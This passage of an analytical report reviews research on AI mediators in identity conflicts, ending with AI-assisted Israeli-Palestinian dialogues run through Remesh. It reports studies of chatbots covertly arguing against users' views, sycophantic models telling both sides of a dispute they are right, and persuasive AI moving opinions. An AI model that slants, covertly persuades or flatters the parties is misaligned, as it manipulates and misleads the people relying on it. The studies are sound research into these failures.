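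For a second trial, with 22 students, the researchers told the AI to affirm less, challenge vague answers and ask about backup plans. One of the new questions was "What if your roommate sees this completely differently?" The share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%. Trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly, perhaps because people find such an assistant less pleasant, or because the sample was small. The researchers do not report in the main results whether the issues also became less important to these students, which was the purpose of the change. No negotiation followed in either trial, so it is unknown whether the preparation helped.

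Flexibility is a reasonable goal in a dispute about vacuuming, but in one about a holy site, a falling importance rating could equally reflect weakened conviction. A preparatory conversation might do better to find out which issues a worshipper would trade and which she would not, and to pass that on accurately.

### Tests with simulated disputants

Real conflicts are hard to study because most mediation is confidential, so some researchers have language models play the parties. *CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,661 dialogues between speakers from different countries. GPT-4o-mini wrote the dialogues based on value differences recorded in the World Values Survey and introduced a conflict at a chosen turn.

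Lee and colleagues then asked six models where a mediator should step in. The models picked the right turn in 11% to 36% of dialogues, while guessing would succeed in about 17%. Five of the six usually intervened too early. Three smaller models improved to over 91% after training on the benchmark, although they may partly have learned how these particular dialogues introduce a conflict. The six models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may time their interventions better.

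The benchmark's definition of success is a bigger problem for identity-based conflicts. A mediation succeeds if a speaker moves up a six-stage scale of intercultural sensitivity, which runs from failing to notice cultural differences to living comfortably with several cultural frames. The fourth stage, acceptance, means recognising a different outlook as equally valid. A Hindu litigant who fully understands the Muslim claim and respects the people who make it, but still thinks it mistaken, may therefore count as needing further improvement.

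The scale's third stage, minimisation, could still be useful to a mediator. It covers people who play down real differences by appealing to what everyone has in common, which is close to flattening, and the scale treats this as a shortcoming. Yet in the benchmark's illustration, the AI settles a disagreement about what makes a good neighbour by pointing to the shared value of a pleasant place to live.

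Lee and colleagues warn that a speaker who sounds accepting may only be saving face, and they caution against using the scale to suppress legitimate disagreement by calling it ethnocentric. Both warnings apply equally to a mediator trained to score well on the benchmark.

In *From Moderation to Mediation*, Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) had twelve models analyse real quarrels in 737 Reddit threads and write calming messages. Another model graded the messages against principles that people had checked. All twelve models received their lowest grades for messages in threads about religion, though the gap was small.

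To see what such messages might achieve, Li and colleagues had a language model write the users' replies. Toxic language fell, while argumentativeness hardly changed. This is roughly what a mediator should want if the disagreement is real, since the parties still argue but insult each other less, although Li and colleagues treat the lack of change in argumentativeness as a weakness. However, both results come from one model's simulation of angry people, and real users might reject the mediator.

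| Study | Disputants | Opposing party | Who judged the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argyle and colleagues | People arguing for their own views | Another participant | The participants |
| Hale and Gratch | People playing a seller | GPT-4o | Points based on each party's priorities; a model for emotion |
| Bergen and Kraus | Students playing a roommate | Two fictional roommates, never met | The students; a model and a human coder for affirmation |
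| Lee and colleagues | Simulated | Simulated | Models, which the researchers checked against human ratings |
| Li and colleagues | Real threads, with simulated replies | Simulated | Models and automatic measures of language |

Only Argyle and colleagues had people defend their own convictions to someone who disagreed, and those people did not have to settle anything. The studies with simulated participants make it easy to find a mediator's faults, such as interrupting too early. They are weak evidence that a mediator works, because a simulated worshipper can accept any reframing without giving anything up.

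### How far a mediator could move people

An AI that can argue well can still do so when it acts as a mediator, even if nobody has asked it to take sides. Persuasion experiments give some idea of how much influence it would have if its instructions or training favoured one party.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, mostly about British policy. The AI systems moved people's agreement by about 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues and could win up to £1,000. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of human persuaders. In a separate test, people could give part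 of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a chat on an unrelated subject, talking to an AI increased the average donation by about 21p, and talking to a professional fundraiser increased it by about 7p.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. It produced replies of nearly 300 words almost instantly, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. A developer could therefore reduce a mediator's influence by keeping its messages short. Bergen and Kraus limited their mediator's messages to three sentences, though for other reasons.

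The AI's effect also faded, dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later. This is less reassuring for agreements than for opinions, because a delegate who signs under the influence of a persuasive conversation remains bound after the effect wears off. A cooling-off period before signing would help.

People may hold sacred values more firmly than policy opinions, but Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* that short conversations can shift moral values too.

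In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 Americans a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, some participants' chatbots quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This changed support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which was not distinguishable from zero, although a broader index of opinion showed a small effect. A single openly persuasive conversation changed support by 21 points.

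The covert version had little effect partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to influence never encountered the topic. Even among those who did, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation, perhaps because a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained argument. A mediator faces neither difficulty, since the parties have come to discuss at length the issue on which it might be slanted.

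A smaller experiment within the same study is therefore a better guide. Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to weigh the pros and cons or to present social media favourably. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.03 for eight weeks of covert argument and 0.36 for the openly persuasive conversation. Three weeks later, the favourable version's effect was 0.10. The comparison is rough because the topics differ, but it suggests that a slanted assistant can have a real effect once people are discussing the subject it is slanted on.

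These figures show how much AI can change opinions when it is instructed to persuade, on issues that few people tie to their identity. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because opinions on it should be easy to move, and they expect smaller effects on polarised issues. The assistant in Argyle and colleagues' experiment was not instructed to persuade, and it produced no extra change of opinion. At Ayodhya, a slanted mediator would probably have influenced undecided people most, and those who held the site sacred much less. Such a mediator could persuade a delegation to accept terms that its most committed supporters at home would still reject.

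## Tests of whether models represent dissent faithfully

In an audit, researchers give a model opinions whose content they know and check how much of that content appears in the text it writes. Audits can use far more opinions than a trial with live groups, and they can catch omissions that participants would miss. But they test the model's output, not the parties' reactions, so a good audit score does not predict how a text will affect a conflict. A summary of the Ayodhya dispute could report every grievance accurately and still lack legitimacy, because neither community had agreed to let an AI speak for it. It might also make the town angrier, even if an inaccurate summary would have calmed people for a while.

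### Summaries of a thousand opinions

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested 18 models from 2025 or earlier, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. The researchers collected 1,000 Americans' opinions on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and how AI had changed people's lives. They also asked each person whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the US, and counted those who said yes as the minority.

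The researchers trained a small model to score the summaries from 0 to 1, using ratings from 4,500 other people who had each written an opinion and judged how well a summary reflected it. All 18 models scored lower on representing the minority than on representing everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The 0.08 gap equals about two-thirds of a point on the five-point scale the human raters used, and slightly exceeds the difference between the best and worst models' overall scores.

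People often misjudge what others think, so the researchers also identified minorities by using embeddings to find the opinions least like the rest. With 300 opinions on each of ten questions, these outliers scored 0.036 lower than the other opinions on average. For randomly chosen groups, the gap was 0.001.

The random comparison rules out chance, but some gap is unavoidable because a short summary will always resemble common opinions more than rare ones. The method may also classify people as outliers when they hold a common view but express it oddly. The scoring model is imperfect, since its predictions correlated with people's ratings at only about 0.48. Still, the gap for outliers varied only from 0.031 to 0.040 between models of very different size and ability. Models have improved since, but such a small difference gives little reason to expect that greater capability alone will close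 the gap.

The order of the opinions seems to matter little. A test of two models in the audit's appendix found no consistent advantage for opinions near the start or end of the list. The audit nevertheless lists order bias among its findings, and Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite the audit as evidence that order affects summaries.

Models may also omit some kinds of claim more than others. *DOCKET* (2026) compared model-written comments on proposed US regulations with comments from people and organisations. Procedural points made up 60% of the models' claims but only 16% of the human ones, and claims based on experience nearly disappeared from the models' comments, at 0.8%. Writing a comment is a different task from summarising one. If the same pattern appears in summaries, a Muslim resident's memory of the day the mosque fell could become a point about the proper procedure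 for managing religious sites, with her grievance left out.

### Why small groups gave minorities more weight

In the Habermas Machine trials, the revised statements gave minorities more weight than their share of the group. This seems to contradict the audit, but the two studies differ in several ways that could explain the discrepancy.

| | Habermas Machine trials | Audit of large-scale summaries |
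|---|---|---|
| Opinions behind each text | About five | 300 or 1,000 |
| Model | Trained on participants' rankings | General-purpose models |
| Critiques | One round | None |
| Who counts as the minority | The smaller side on the question | People who think most others disagree with them, or outliers |
| Measure | How far the text leans towards the minority's side | How well the text reflects each person's opinion, as a model predicts it |
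| Result | Weight of 0.36 for minorities averaging 29% of their groups | Scores lower by about 0.02 to 0.08 |

A lone dissenter supplies a fifth of the model's input in a group of five but only a thousandth in a group of 1,000, where a short summary cannot mention everyone. The researchers who ran the audit think the gap was larger on tariffs because fewer people considered themselves a minority on that topic. Training may also matter, since the Habermas Machine predicts how each member will react to a draft, while the audited models were only instructed to summarise.

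The critiques probably explain the extra weight, because it appeared only after members had objected to the first statement. The audit had no step in which people could object to a summary.

The two measures can also give conflicting results for the same text. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people oppose a plan, and a ten-sentence summary gives one sentence to their view and nine to the supporters' view. The summary represents the minority roughly in proportion to its size, but opponents will probably rate it lower than supporters will. Neither measure can establish how much space a minority ought to have.

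Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a model the same opinions in groups of five and of 1,000, with and without critiques, and scoring every text both ways.

### Whether statements match their groups, and who can steer them

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) compared group statements with the majority's position. A classifier labelled each opinion and each statement as agreeing with a proposal, disagreeing with it, or ambiguous. The Habermas Machine's statement did not match the majority's label in 56% of cases. For three other models, the mismatch rate was 56% to 63%.

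If three members support a proposal and two oppose it, the majority rule requires a statement that agrees with the proposal. A mediator may instead want a statement that sets out both positions, but the test would probably class that as ambiguous and so count it as a mismatch. The classifier was also trained on individual opinions, which tend to be more one-sided than group statements. The result is a good reason not to infer the majority's view from a statement alone, but it does not establish that the statements misrepresented anyone.

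*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that a high ranking may only mean that everybody found the wording acceptable enough. Members' approval therefore would not show whether the model had represented dissent faithfully either.

Gudiño-Rosero also found that one participant can sometimes steer a group's statement by writing for the model instead of the other members. This worked best when opinion was evenly split. Safeguards only partly reduced the problem, and they changed some statements that nobody had tampered with. The tests used relatively small models, and members had no chance to criticise or reject the result. A vote would probably stop a crude distortion, but it might not stop a subtle one that pleased most of the group. In an identity-based conflict, both sides would have a strong motive to manipulate the statement, and each could plausibly accuse the other of doing it.

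The same dissertation reports a more encouraging result about dissent within parties. Gudiño-Rosero built AI agents from Swiss lawmakers' parliamentary records and had another model draft a joint statement for each party. In 47 of 62 comparisons, the draft clearly represented more of the party's internal factions than its press release did. However, press releases are meant to present a united party, so they are easy to beat on this measure. The agents also judged the texts themselves. For the Social Democrats, their ratings of the press releases correlated at 0.68 with ratings based on real speeches. The correlation was below 0.43 for The Centre, where the drafts did better in nine out of ten comparisons.

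### AI representatives

Some systems use models to represent each participant as well as to draft the common text. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where an agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. The agent can then join discussions while the user is away, writing an opinion and ranking possible group statements.

Agents wrote more similar opinions when they did not consult their users (average cosine similarity 0.745) than when the users had been interviewed on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. Low and colleagues suggest that the model's default view of a topic may be replacing the user's. The evidence is limited because only 33 opinions followed an interview, and users who completed one may already have had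 more distinctive views. Users could correct their agents at any time, but only 8 of 91 revised an opinion.

The platform's winning statements were also rather general. Two AI judges gave them 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how ready they were to be put into practice, compared with 3.9 and 2.9 for statements from a model told to be specific. But the judges disagreed about whether the specific statements represented the users. One preferred them to a standard summary in 26% of comparisons and the other in 87%, so the choice of AI judge can reverse the result when testing how well a text represents people.

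In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) began with 1,000 discussions in which agents representing simulated people drafted rules for AI systems. The agents agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers then switched to dividing a budget among four priorities, a task in which one priority could gain only if another lost.

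The researchers measured an agent's influence by how closely the group's budget matched the one its principal wanted. If the principal wanted to divide the money 70, 10, 10 and 10, and the group settled on 40, 20, 20 and 20, the differences add up to 60. The similarity is 100 minus half of that, or 70. Across 5,947 discussions, agents moved the result towards their principals' wishes. They had more influence if they spoke later, or if their principals told them to write more or cooperate less. Influence also depended on the underlying model, so one community could have less influence than another only because it had chosen a different company's agent.

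Agents thus appear able to keep pressing for a preference when it is a number in a budget, but to settle very quickly in open-ended drafting. Neither study tested whether an agent would defend a sacred value, and dividing a budget could not show whether it would. Researchers could test this by giving agents red lines and counting how many endorse a text that crosses one.

In a further experiment, 746 people tried three processes. Their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget. They generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, although one participant felt that theirs "was steamrolled". The other members of each discussion were AI agents playing invented people, so no participant's agent faced an agent representing another real person.

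Simulated groups also tend to agree too much. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found this even when agents started from real participants' beliefs. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested six models against national surveys and a real deliberative poll. The agents' opinions were often too concentrated, and although the agents changed position frequently, they did not reproduce how the real panel's opinions had changed. A mediator who tested a draft on simulated delegates could therefore overestimate its support.

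### Sycophancy, language and dialect

A mediator often talks to each party alone, so a sycophantic model can agree with both. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls it moral sycophancy when a model takes the user's side in a moral conflict, whichever side that is. Researchers test for it by presenting the same conflict from each person's perspective and checking whether the model tells both that they did nothing wrong.

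Such flattery also affects people. In a live experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those given a sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than those given a non-sycophantic one, and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. These were personal quarrels, but the result fits the signs of entrenchment that Bergen and Kraus saw in students who prepared with an affirming AI.

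The parties to a mediation might not notice that an AI mediator is flattering them. Enríquez and colleagues describe experiments in which people considered a chatbot unbiased if it agreed with them and biased if it disagreed, although both chatbots were equally slanted. So a mediator that both sides praise as neutral may have flattered both rather than treated them fairly.

Models can also answer differently depending on the language of the prompt. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, found this for geopolitical questions, with a broadly similar pattern across three models. An Israeli asking in Hebrew and a Palestinian asking in Arabic about the same event might therefore receive different accounts from the same mediator. Earlier studies that Chupilkin cites compared models' Hebrew and Arabic answers about deaths in conflict. A mediator's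 developers could make the same comparison for the facts in dispute before the parties arrive.

A related problem arises when a model reads contradictory accounts in different languages. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that language usually did not determine which claim appeared in the answer, but where it did, models often strongly favored one language over another. These preferences were largely the same in models from different political and cultural spheres, so asking a second company's model may not reveal the bias.

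Using a party's own language can make a model less sensitive to who that party is. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) asked models how people in different countries would answer questions. In Arabic, the models gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of the questions, compared with 46.5% in English. Iraq and Sudan, for example, received nearly the same answers. A mediator working from a person's own words may do better than a model guessing from her nationality, but if it fills gaps in what she wrote, it may use the views of a generic Arabic speaker.

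People who write non-standard English face a similar disadvantage. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found that models did worse on test questions written in non-standard dialects, and linked the errors to specific grammatical features. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that bias increases when a model compares texts directly, as a mediator does with two parties' statements. Developers could test for this by rewriting one party's grievance in standard English and checking whether the mediator's draft changes.

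Existing tests of AI mediators can miss these faults. *SoCRATES* (2026), a benchmark built on simulated disputes, runs every conversation in English, even when the parties have different cultural identities. It mainly measures whether the parties reach consensus and does not score whether they are satisfied or find the process fair. A mediator could therefore score well and still misread a party who writes in Arabic.

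## AI-assisted dialogue in real conflicts

Most tests of AI mediators use paid volunteers, students or simulated disputants. In the spring of 2024, researchers and peacebuilders used a language model with Israelis and Palestinians while their peoples were at war. The Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 had killed about 1,200 people in Israel. The war that followed had killed more than 30,000 people in Gaza by that spring, according to Gaza's health ministry.

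Konya and colleagues ran the project with the Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of organisations working for peace in the region, and recruited participants from its member organisations. The participants were therefore peacebuilders, not negotiators or a cross-section of the public. Peacebuilders often keep unofficial channels open when governments stop talking, but the attack and the war had badly damaged trust even among them. Many people involved doubted that a joint dialogue could achieve anything.

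### Three separate dialogues, then a joint one

The organisers therefore began with a separate dialogue for each of three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. They treated the last group as a separate side because its members may not fully identify with either of the others. The first group to take part would have no encouraging results from the other sides to rely on. The organisers asked Israeli Jews to take that risk because theirs was the more powerful side.

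Each dialogue, including the joint one at the end, followed the same steps:

1. Israeli and Palestinian reviewers agree on the questions.
2. Participants answer anonymously in their own words on Remesh, an online platform, and vote on some of one another's answers. Software predicts the votes they did not cast.
3. Bridging-based ranking picks out the answers most likely to have support across the groups.
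4. A model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series lists the distinct ideas in those answers and writes a short statement for each, keeping the participants' words where it can.
5. Native speakers compare the statements with the original answers, and representatives of the sides revise them until they consider them fair.
6. Participants rate their agreement with every statement and rank the statements in order. AI plays no part in this vote.
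7. A small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators discusses the results and plans the next dialogue.

In the final joint vote, the researchers reported each statement's approval in the group that liked it least, and weighted the three groups equally in the ranking. A statement could fail this vote, whereas the Habermas Machine always returns a winner, even if nobody would sign it.

The organisers also let native speakers decide how the model should work in their language. In a blind comparison of several versions of the statements, reviewers preferred those from a model whose instructions and examples were in Hebrew or Palestinian Arabic instead of English. In the live joint dialogue, however, Google Translate translated participants' answers, and no one checked the translations. The organisers warned participants about this and asked them to write clearly, but one was still unsure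 of having been understood, partly because of the translation.

Konya and colleagues estimate that the model cut drafting to a few hours, whereas a politically sensitive text can take months to negotiate. The estimate is plausible, although nobody timed a human team drafting from the same answers. The speed allowed the researchers to run four rounds between April and July.

### Justifying an attack and explaining it

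In the separate dialogues, Israeli Jews and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza described their red lines, both what they would not accept from the other side and what they would not do themselves. Konya and colleagues then compared the two groups' answers.

| Who set the red line | What they would not accept | Related limit the other side set for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli Jews | Harming Israeli citizens | Supporting or justifying violence |
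| Israeli Jews | Justifying the attack of 7 October | Supporting or justifying violence |
| Israeli Jews | Calling for Israel's destruction | Refusing to recognise the Israeli side |
| Palestinians | Calling for forced displacement | Talk of deporting Palestinians |
| Palestinians | Denying the other's existence and Palestinians' rights | Depriving Palestinians of human rights |
| Palestinians | Supporting the war and the army, and seeing the army as moral | Harming Palestinian civilians |

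People on each side could see the limits the other side had set itself, and they were not asked to trade anything for them. That probably made the joint dialogue easier to agree to. But the last pair does not match well. An Israeli could oppose harming Palestinian civilians and still support the war and regard the army as moral. Konya and colleagues caution that the paired red lines are not equivalent. A mediator who presented this pair as an agreement would hide a serious dispute.

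When the facilitators reviewed the second red line, some feared that a ban on justifying 7 October would also stop anyone from discussing why it had happened, and so unfairly limit a joint dialogue. They agreed that participants could explain the attack by saying what caused it, but still could not justify it by claiming that it was morally right. Participants later used this distinction themselves, with phrases such as "I won't justify [X], but an explanation is…"

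This is a good example of clarifying a red line without weakening it. The Israeli participants kept their objection to anyone who called the attack right, and Palestinians could still talk about the events that preceded it. People worked out this distinction in conversation, and the language model had only written down the statement that prompted it. A vaguer rule against "divisive language about 7 October" might have won quick approval, but the two sides would have discovered later that they understood it differently.

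The distinction will not always be easy to apply. Someone who says "The blockade led to the attack" may be analyzing causes or trying to shift the blame, and listeners may disagree about which. The same rule must protect an Israeli who explains a military decision in Gaza without defending it.

Many people outside the dialogue would have crossed the line, or appeared to. PSR and Tel Aviv University's *Palestinian-Israeli Pulse* (2024), a poll from the same July, found that 81% of Palestinians thought suffering under the siege of Gaza justified Hamas's attack in October 2023. Some may have meant that the attack was right, and others that the siege explained it. Asking about the two separately would give a mediator a much better idea of how far apart Palestinians and Israelis were.

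### What the peacebuilders endorsed

The joint dialogue produced five demands addressed to world leaders and five messages to people living in the region.

| Addressed to | Statement, in brief | Agreement in the least favourable group |
|---|---|---|
| World leaders | An immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages | 92% |
| World leaders | Recognition of both sides' trauma | 93% |
| World leaders | An international fund to lay the foundations for a comprehensive solution | 93% |
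| World leaders | A place for civil society in peacebuilding discussions | 94% |
| World leaders | A global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 90% |
| Residents | Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% |
| Residents | Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 92% |
| Residents | Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate peace | 84% |
| Residents | Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% |
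| Residents | Create a regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% |

Some of these statements are quite specific. The first demand, which participants ranked highest, specifies what should happen and when. The call to end the occupation is also far from bland. Konya and colleagues avoided the word "occupation" in their own account to stay neutral, but they had instructed the model to preserve participants' language. A mediating system that applied its developers' neutral vocabulary to the parties' texts would probably have removed the word.

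Other statements leave much more unresolved. People can support self-determination for both peoples while disagreeing about borders, refugees and Jerusalem, which none of the ten statements mentions. Konya and colleagues warn that ranking by agreement may favour "anodyne" statements over ones concrete enough for a peace agreement. They told the model to be concise but not vague, but this could not change which answers the ranking selected as its input.

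The separate dialogues recorded what each group wanted before it had to agree with the others, so they can be compared with the joint statements to look for omissions. Israeli Jews envisioned two democratic countries that cooperated on security and the economy. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza wanted an independent Palestinian state, and Palestinian citizens of Israel wanted a Palestinian state to be recognized. All three groups' visions included a Palestinian state, but the joint statements mention only self-determination and a "comprehensive solution".

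This apparent loss of detail may be due to the questions, since the joint ones asked for demands and messages, while the earlier ones asked for visions. Konya and colleagues also published only a selection of the joint results, so there may be a more specific statement among the unpublished ones.

A summary can also lose detail. Konya and colleagues grouped the values from the separate dialogues under headings. One heading, "Equality", covered a value that Palestinian citizens of Israel had written as "Justice, equality and liberation for all". The researchers say that the headings capture only a common thread, and they printed the full wording beside them. This was the right precaution, because a diplomat who saw only the headings would not know that anyone had mentioned liberation.

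The Hebrew and Arabic versions of the joint statements also differ slightly. In Arabic, people must "demand" an end to the occupation, while in Hebrew they must "call for" it. The Hebrew text rejects "every form" of violence, while the Arabic text condemns violence but omits that phrase. Native speakers had checked the translations and may have chosen the most natural wording in each language. But a Palestinian who thinks international law permits some armed resistance might sign the Arabic sentence and hesitate over the Hebrew one. Before a vote on a binding text, each side should see an exact translation of what the other is approving.

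### How much the percentages show

Around 138 people took part in the joint dialogue: 109 Israeli Jews, 17 Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and 12 Palestinian citizens of Israel. Only 71 voted on all ten statements: 50 Israeli Jews, 14 Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and seven Palestinian citizens of Israel.

Participation was anonymous, so the researchers could not track individuals from the dialogue to the vote. People who disliked the process may have been more likely to drop out. Suppose the 50 Israeli Jews who voted had all taken part in the dialogue, 84% of them agreed with a statement, and only 60% of the 59 who did not vote would have agreed. Agreement among all 109 would then be 71%, which is still a majority but a much smaller one.

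Giving each group equal weight prevented the largest from outvoting the others. It also meant that one Palestinian citizen of Israel counted for about as much as seven Israeli Jews in the ranking. That is defensible in a conflict between unequal communities, but it makes the result depend heavily on which members of the smaller groups voted.

Israeli Jews made up 79% of the people in the joint dialogue, so they probably wrote most of the answers. Equal weight didn't correct this imbalance because it came after people had submitted their answers, when bridging-based ranking could reject answers that Palestinians disliked but not add missing ones.

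Konya and colleagues withheld each side's results, fearing that someone might use them to stir up division. Because the groups were so small, readers can still work out some of them from the published minimums. If the percentages are based on those 71 voters, the 84% score must have come from the Israeli Jewish group, with 42 of 50 people agreeing. One dissenter among the seven Palestinian citizens of Israel would have reduced that group's agreement to 86%, so all seven must have agreed with the other nine statements. Organisers who promise to keep each side's results confidential should check what readers can infer from the published numbers.

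The ranking also suggests some disagreement about trauma. Recognition of both sides' trauma came second among the five demands under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the statement with the fewest first-place votes, but last under the Dowdall method, which awards one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on. This can happen when a minority ranks a statement near the top and many others rank it near the bottom.

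ALLMEP's own summary of the project describes such a division. Jewish Israelis tended to emphasise building relationships and addressing trauma, while Palestinians emphasised justice, self-determination and an end to the occupation. Participants also split over strategy, with 53% preferring to pressure leaders and 42% preferring to build public support first. Neither disagreement appears in the joint demands, though both would matter to anyone planning a peace campaign.

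Konya and colleagues compare their figures with those of citizens' assemblies, whose recommendations usually win 60% to 95% support. But assemblies generally recruit from the whole population, while these participants had chosen to work for peace. The study had no control group, so the same people might have agreed on similar demands after an ordinary online survey. The researchers also did not measure whether anyone's convictions weakened.

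They call the project an "existence proof" that such technology can maintain trust in a high-stakes conflict and bridge divisions between distrustful groups. The claim about trust has some support, since the joint dialogue went ahead and people endorsed its results. The claim about bridging divisions goes too far, because the groups may have agreed on most of these points before they started. The authors also had a stake in the outcome. Andrew Konya, the lead author, co-founded Remesh, according to WAPOR's *Webinar on Collecting Public Opinion During Conflict* (2026), and another author works for ALLMEP.

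### From peacebuilders to the general public

The 2024 dialogues were the first phase of a longer ALLMEP project, *AI Pulse*. In February 2025, ALLMEP began questioning representative samples of the Israeli public. The Palestinian rounds needed more preparation, and Paris Peace Forum's *AI Pulse for Peace* (2025) describes plans to start them in June 2025 with what would be the first online panel in Palestine. That same month, about 500 Israeli and Palestinian civil society leaders took part in another online dialogue and poll about ending the war and advancing a two-state solution.

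ALLMEP's *It's Time 2026* (2026) reports that 74% of Israelis support or would accept a deal combining regional normalisation with establishing a Palestinian state, and that 81% of Palestinians can accept one. ALLMEP says four successive polls within a year produced consistent figures, and concludes that both publics are ready for diplomacy.

Other surveys are less encouraging. Mitvim Institute's *The Israeli Foreign Policy Index 2025* (2025) found that 55% of Israelis supported a package that included a demilitarised Palestinian state, the return of the hostages, the dismantling of Hamas's rule and full normalisation with the Arab world. In Tel Aviv University's *Peace Index* (2026), only 29% of Jewish Israelis supported negotiations with the Palestinian Authority, slightly more than the 26% in March 2026. Gallup found limited support for a two-state solution on both sides in 2025. Among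 people aged 50 and over, 26% of Israelis and 46% of Palestinians supported it. In 2012, 61% of Israelis had supported it.

These results may all be accurate, because the surveys asked different people different questions. Tel Aviv University's figure covers only Jewish Israelis. A package deal offers benefits that a bare question about two states does not mention. ALLMEP's figure for Israelis combines people who want the deal with people who would only tolerate it.

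Combining support for an outcome with mere acceptance of it can make a large difference to poll results. In one chart from ALLMEP's *AI Pulse US Poll Report* (2025), 51% of Americans consider an outcome essential or desirable, 40% find it acceptable or tolerable, and 9% reject it. Someone could truthfully report that 91% were open to it, although only about half wanted it. ALLMEP's 2026 announcement does not give a similar breakdown for Israelis and Palestinians.

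A mediator still has good reason to ask what people could tolerate. Peace agreements often depend on people accepting terms they dislike, as in a modus vivendi. But people who call a deal "tolerable" may have firmly decided to live with it, or they may be reluctant and could come to oppose it once it includes a map. A combined figure also makes it harder to tell whether a minority regards the deal as a betrayal. If 74% of Israelis would accept a Palestinian state, the remaining 26% could include many people for whom the land is sacred.

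The July 2024 joint poll by PSR and Tel Aviv University found, to its organisers' surprise, that one-sided incentives raised support for a two-state package to a majority among both Israelis and Palestinians. This need not contradict the backfire effect, since overall support can rise even if the incentives anger a minority. Still, the overall result counts against the assumption that incentives always make a sacred dispute worse.

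The public rounds also differ from the 2024 joint dialogue because ALLMEP has questioned the two publics separately. It describes a cross-border dialogue between them as a longer-term aim. The 2026 figures therefore show what people told a polling project about a possible deal, not whether an AI-assisted exchange brought ordinary Israelis and Palestinians closer together.

### Whether governments used the results

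ALLMEP chose the topics of the joint dialogue partly by asking how it could use the answers. It turned the five demands into a letter for its advocacy with governments, and planned to help its member organisations use the messages to residents in their campaigns. This was a sensible way to avoid producing a text that nobody reads, but it also gave the convener an interest in the outcome. The peacebuilders demanded a place for organisations like their own in diplomatic discussions and an international peace fund, which ALLMEP's *The People's Peace Summit* (2026) calls its "core advocacy demand". They may well have held both views independently. A party that distrusted ALLMEP could still point out that the convener had recruited the participants, picked the topics and then received support for its own programme.

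The clearest claim of influence concerns the New York Declaration, a diplomatic text on a two-state solution that 142 countries supported. ALLMEP held its June 2025 dialogue to prepare for the Paris Call, a meeting of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders convened by France. ALLMEP says many recommendations made in Paris went into the Declaration. Nicolas Kassianides, the French consul general, called the content of the Paris Call the Declaration's "backbone".

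A French diplomat is better placed than most people to know, but France and ALLMEP both had reasons to stress the contribution of civil society. The claim also concerns the Paris Call as a whole, where people talked in person, so the AI-assisted dialogue could account for only part of any influence. Researchers could trace the dialogue's influence by comparing the statements from June, the recommendations from Paris and the final Declaration. A distinctive proposal that appeared in all three, and in no earlier diplomatic text, would be fairly good evidence that the dialogue had an effect.

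The peacebuilders' first demand, a ceasefire and the release of the hostages, was eventually met. ALLMEP's *Paris Peace Forum 2025* (2025) credits President Trump's 20-point plan with securing a ceasefire and the release of all the living hostages. Many governments and protesters had made the same demand, so the outcome is no evidence that the letter had any effect.

### The United Nations' digital dialogues

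The United Nations has used Remesh for peacebuilding since 2020. According to Konya and colleagues, the UN has held more than 60 "digital dialogues" with it in Libya, Yemen, Iraq, Lebanon, Haiti, Bolivia, Bahrain and elsewhere. Some support official negotiations between governments or armed parties, and others support less formal work by UN staff in the country.

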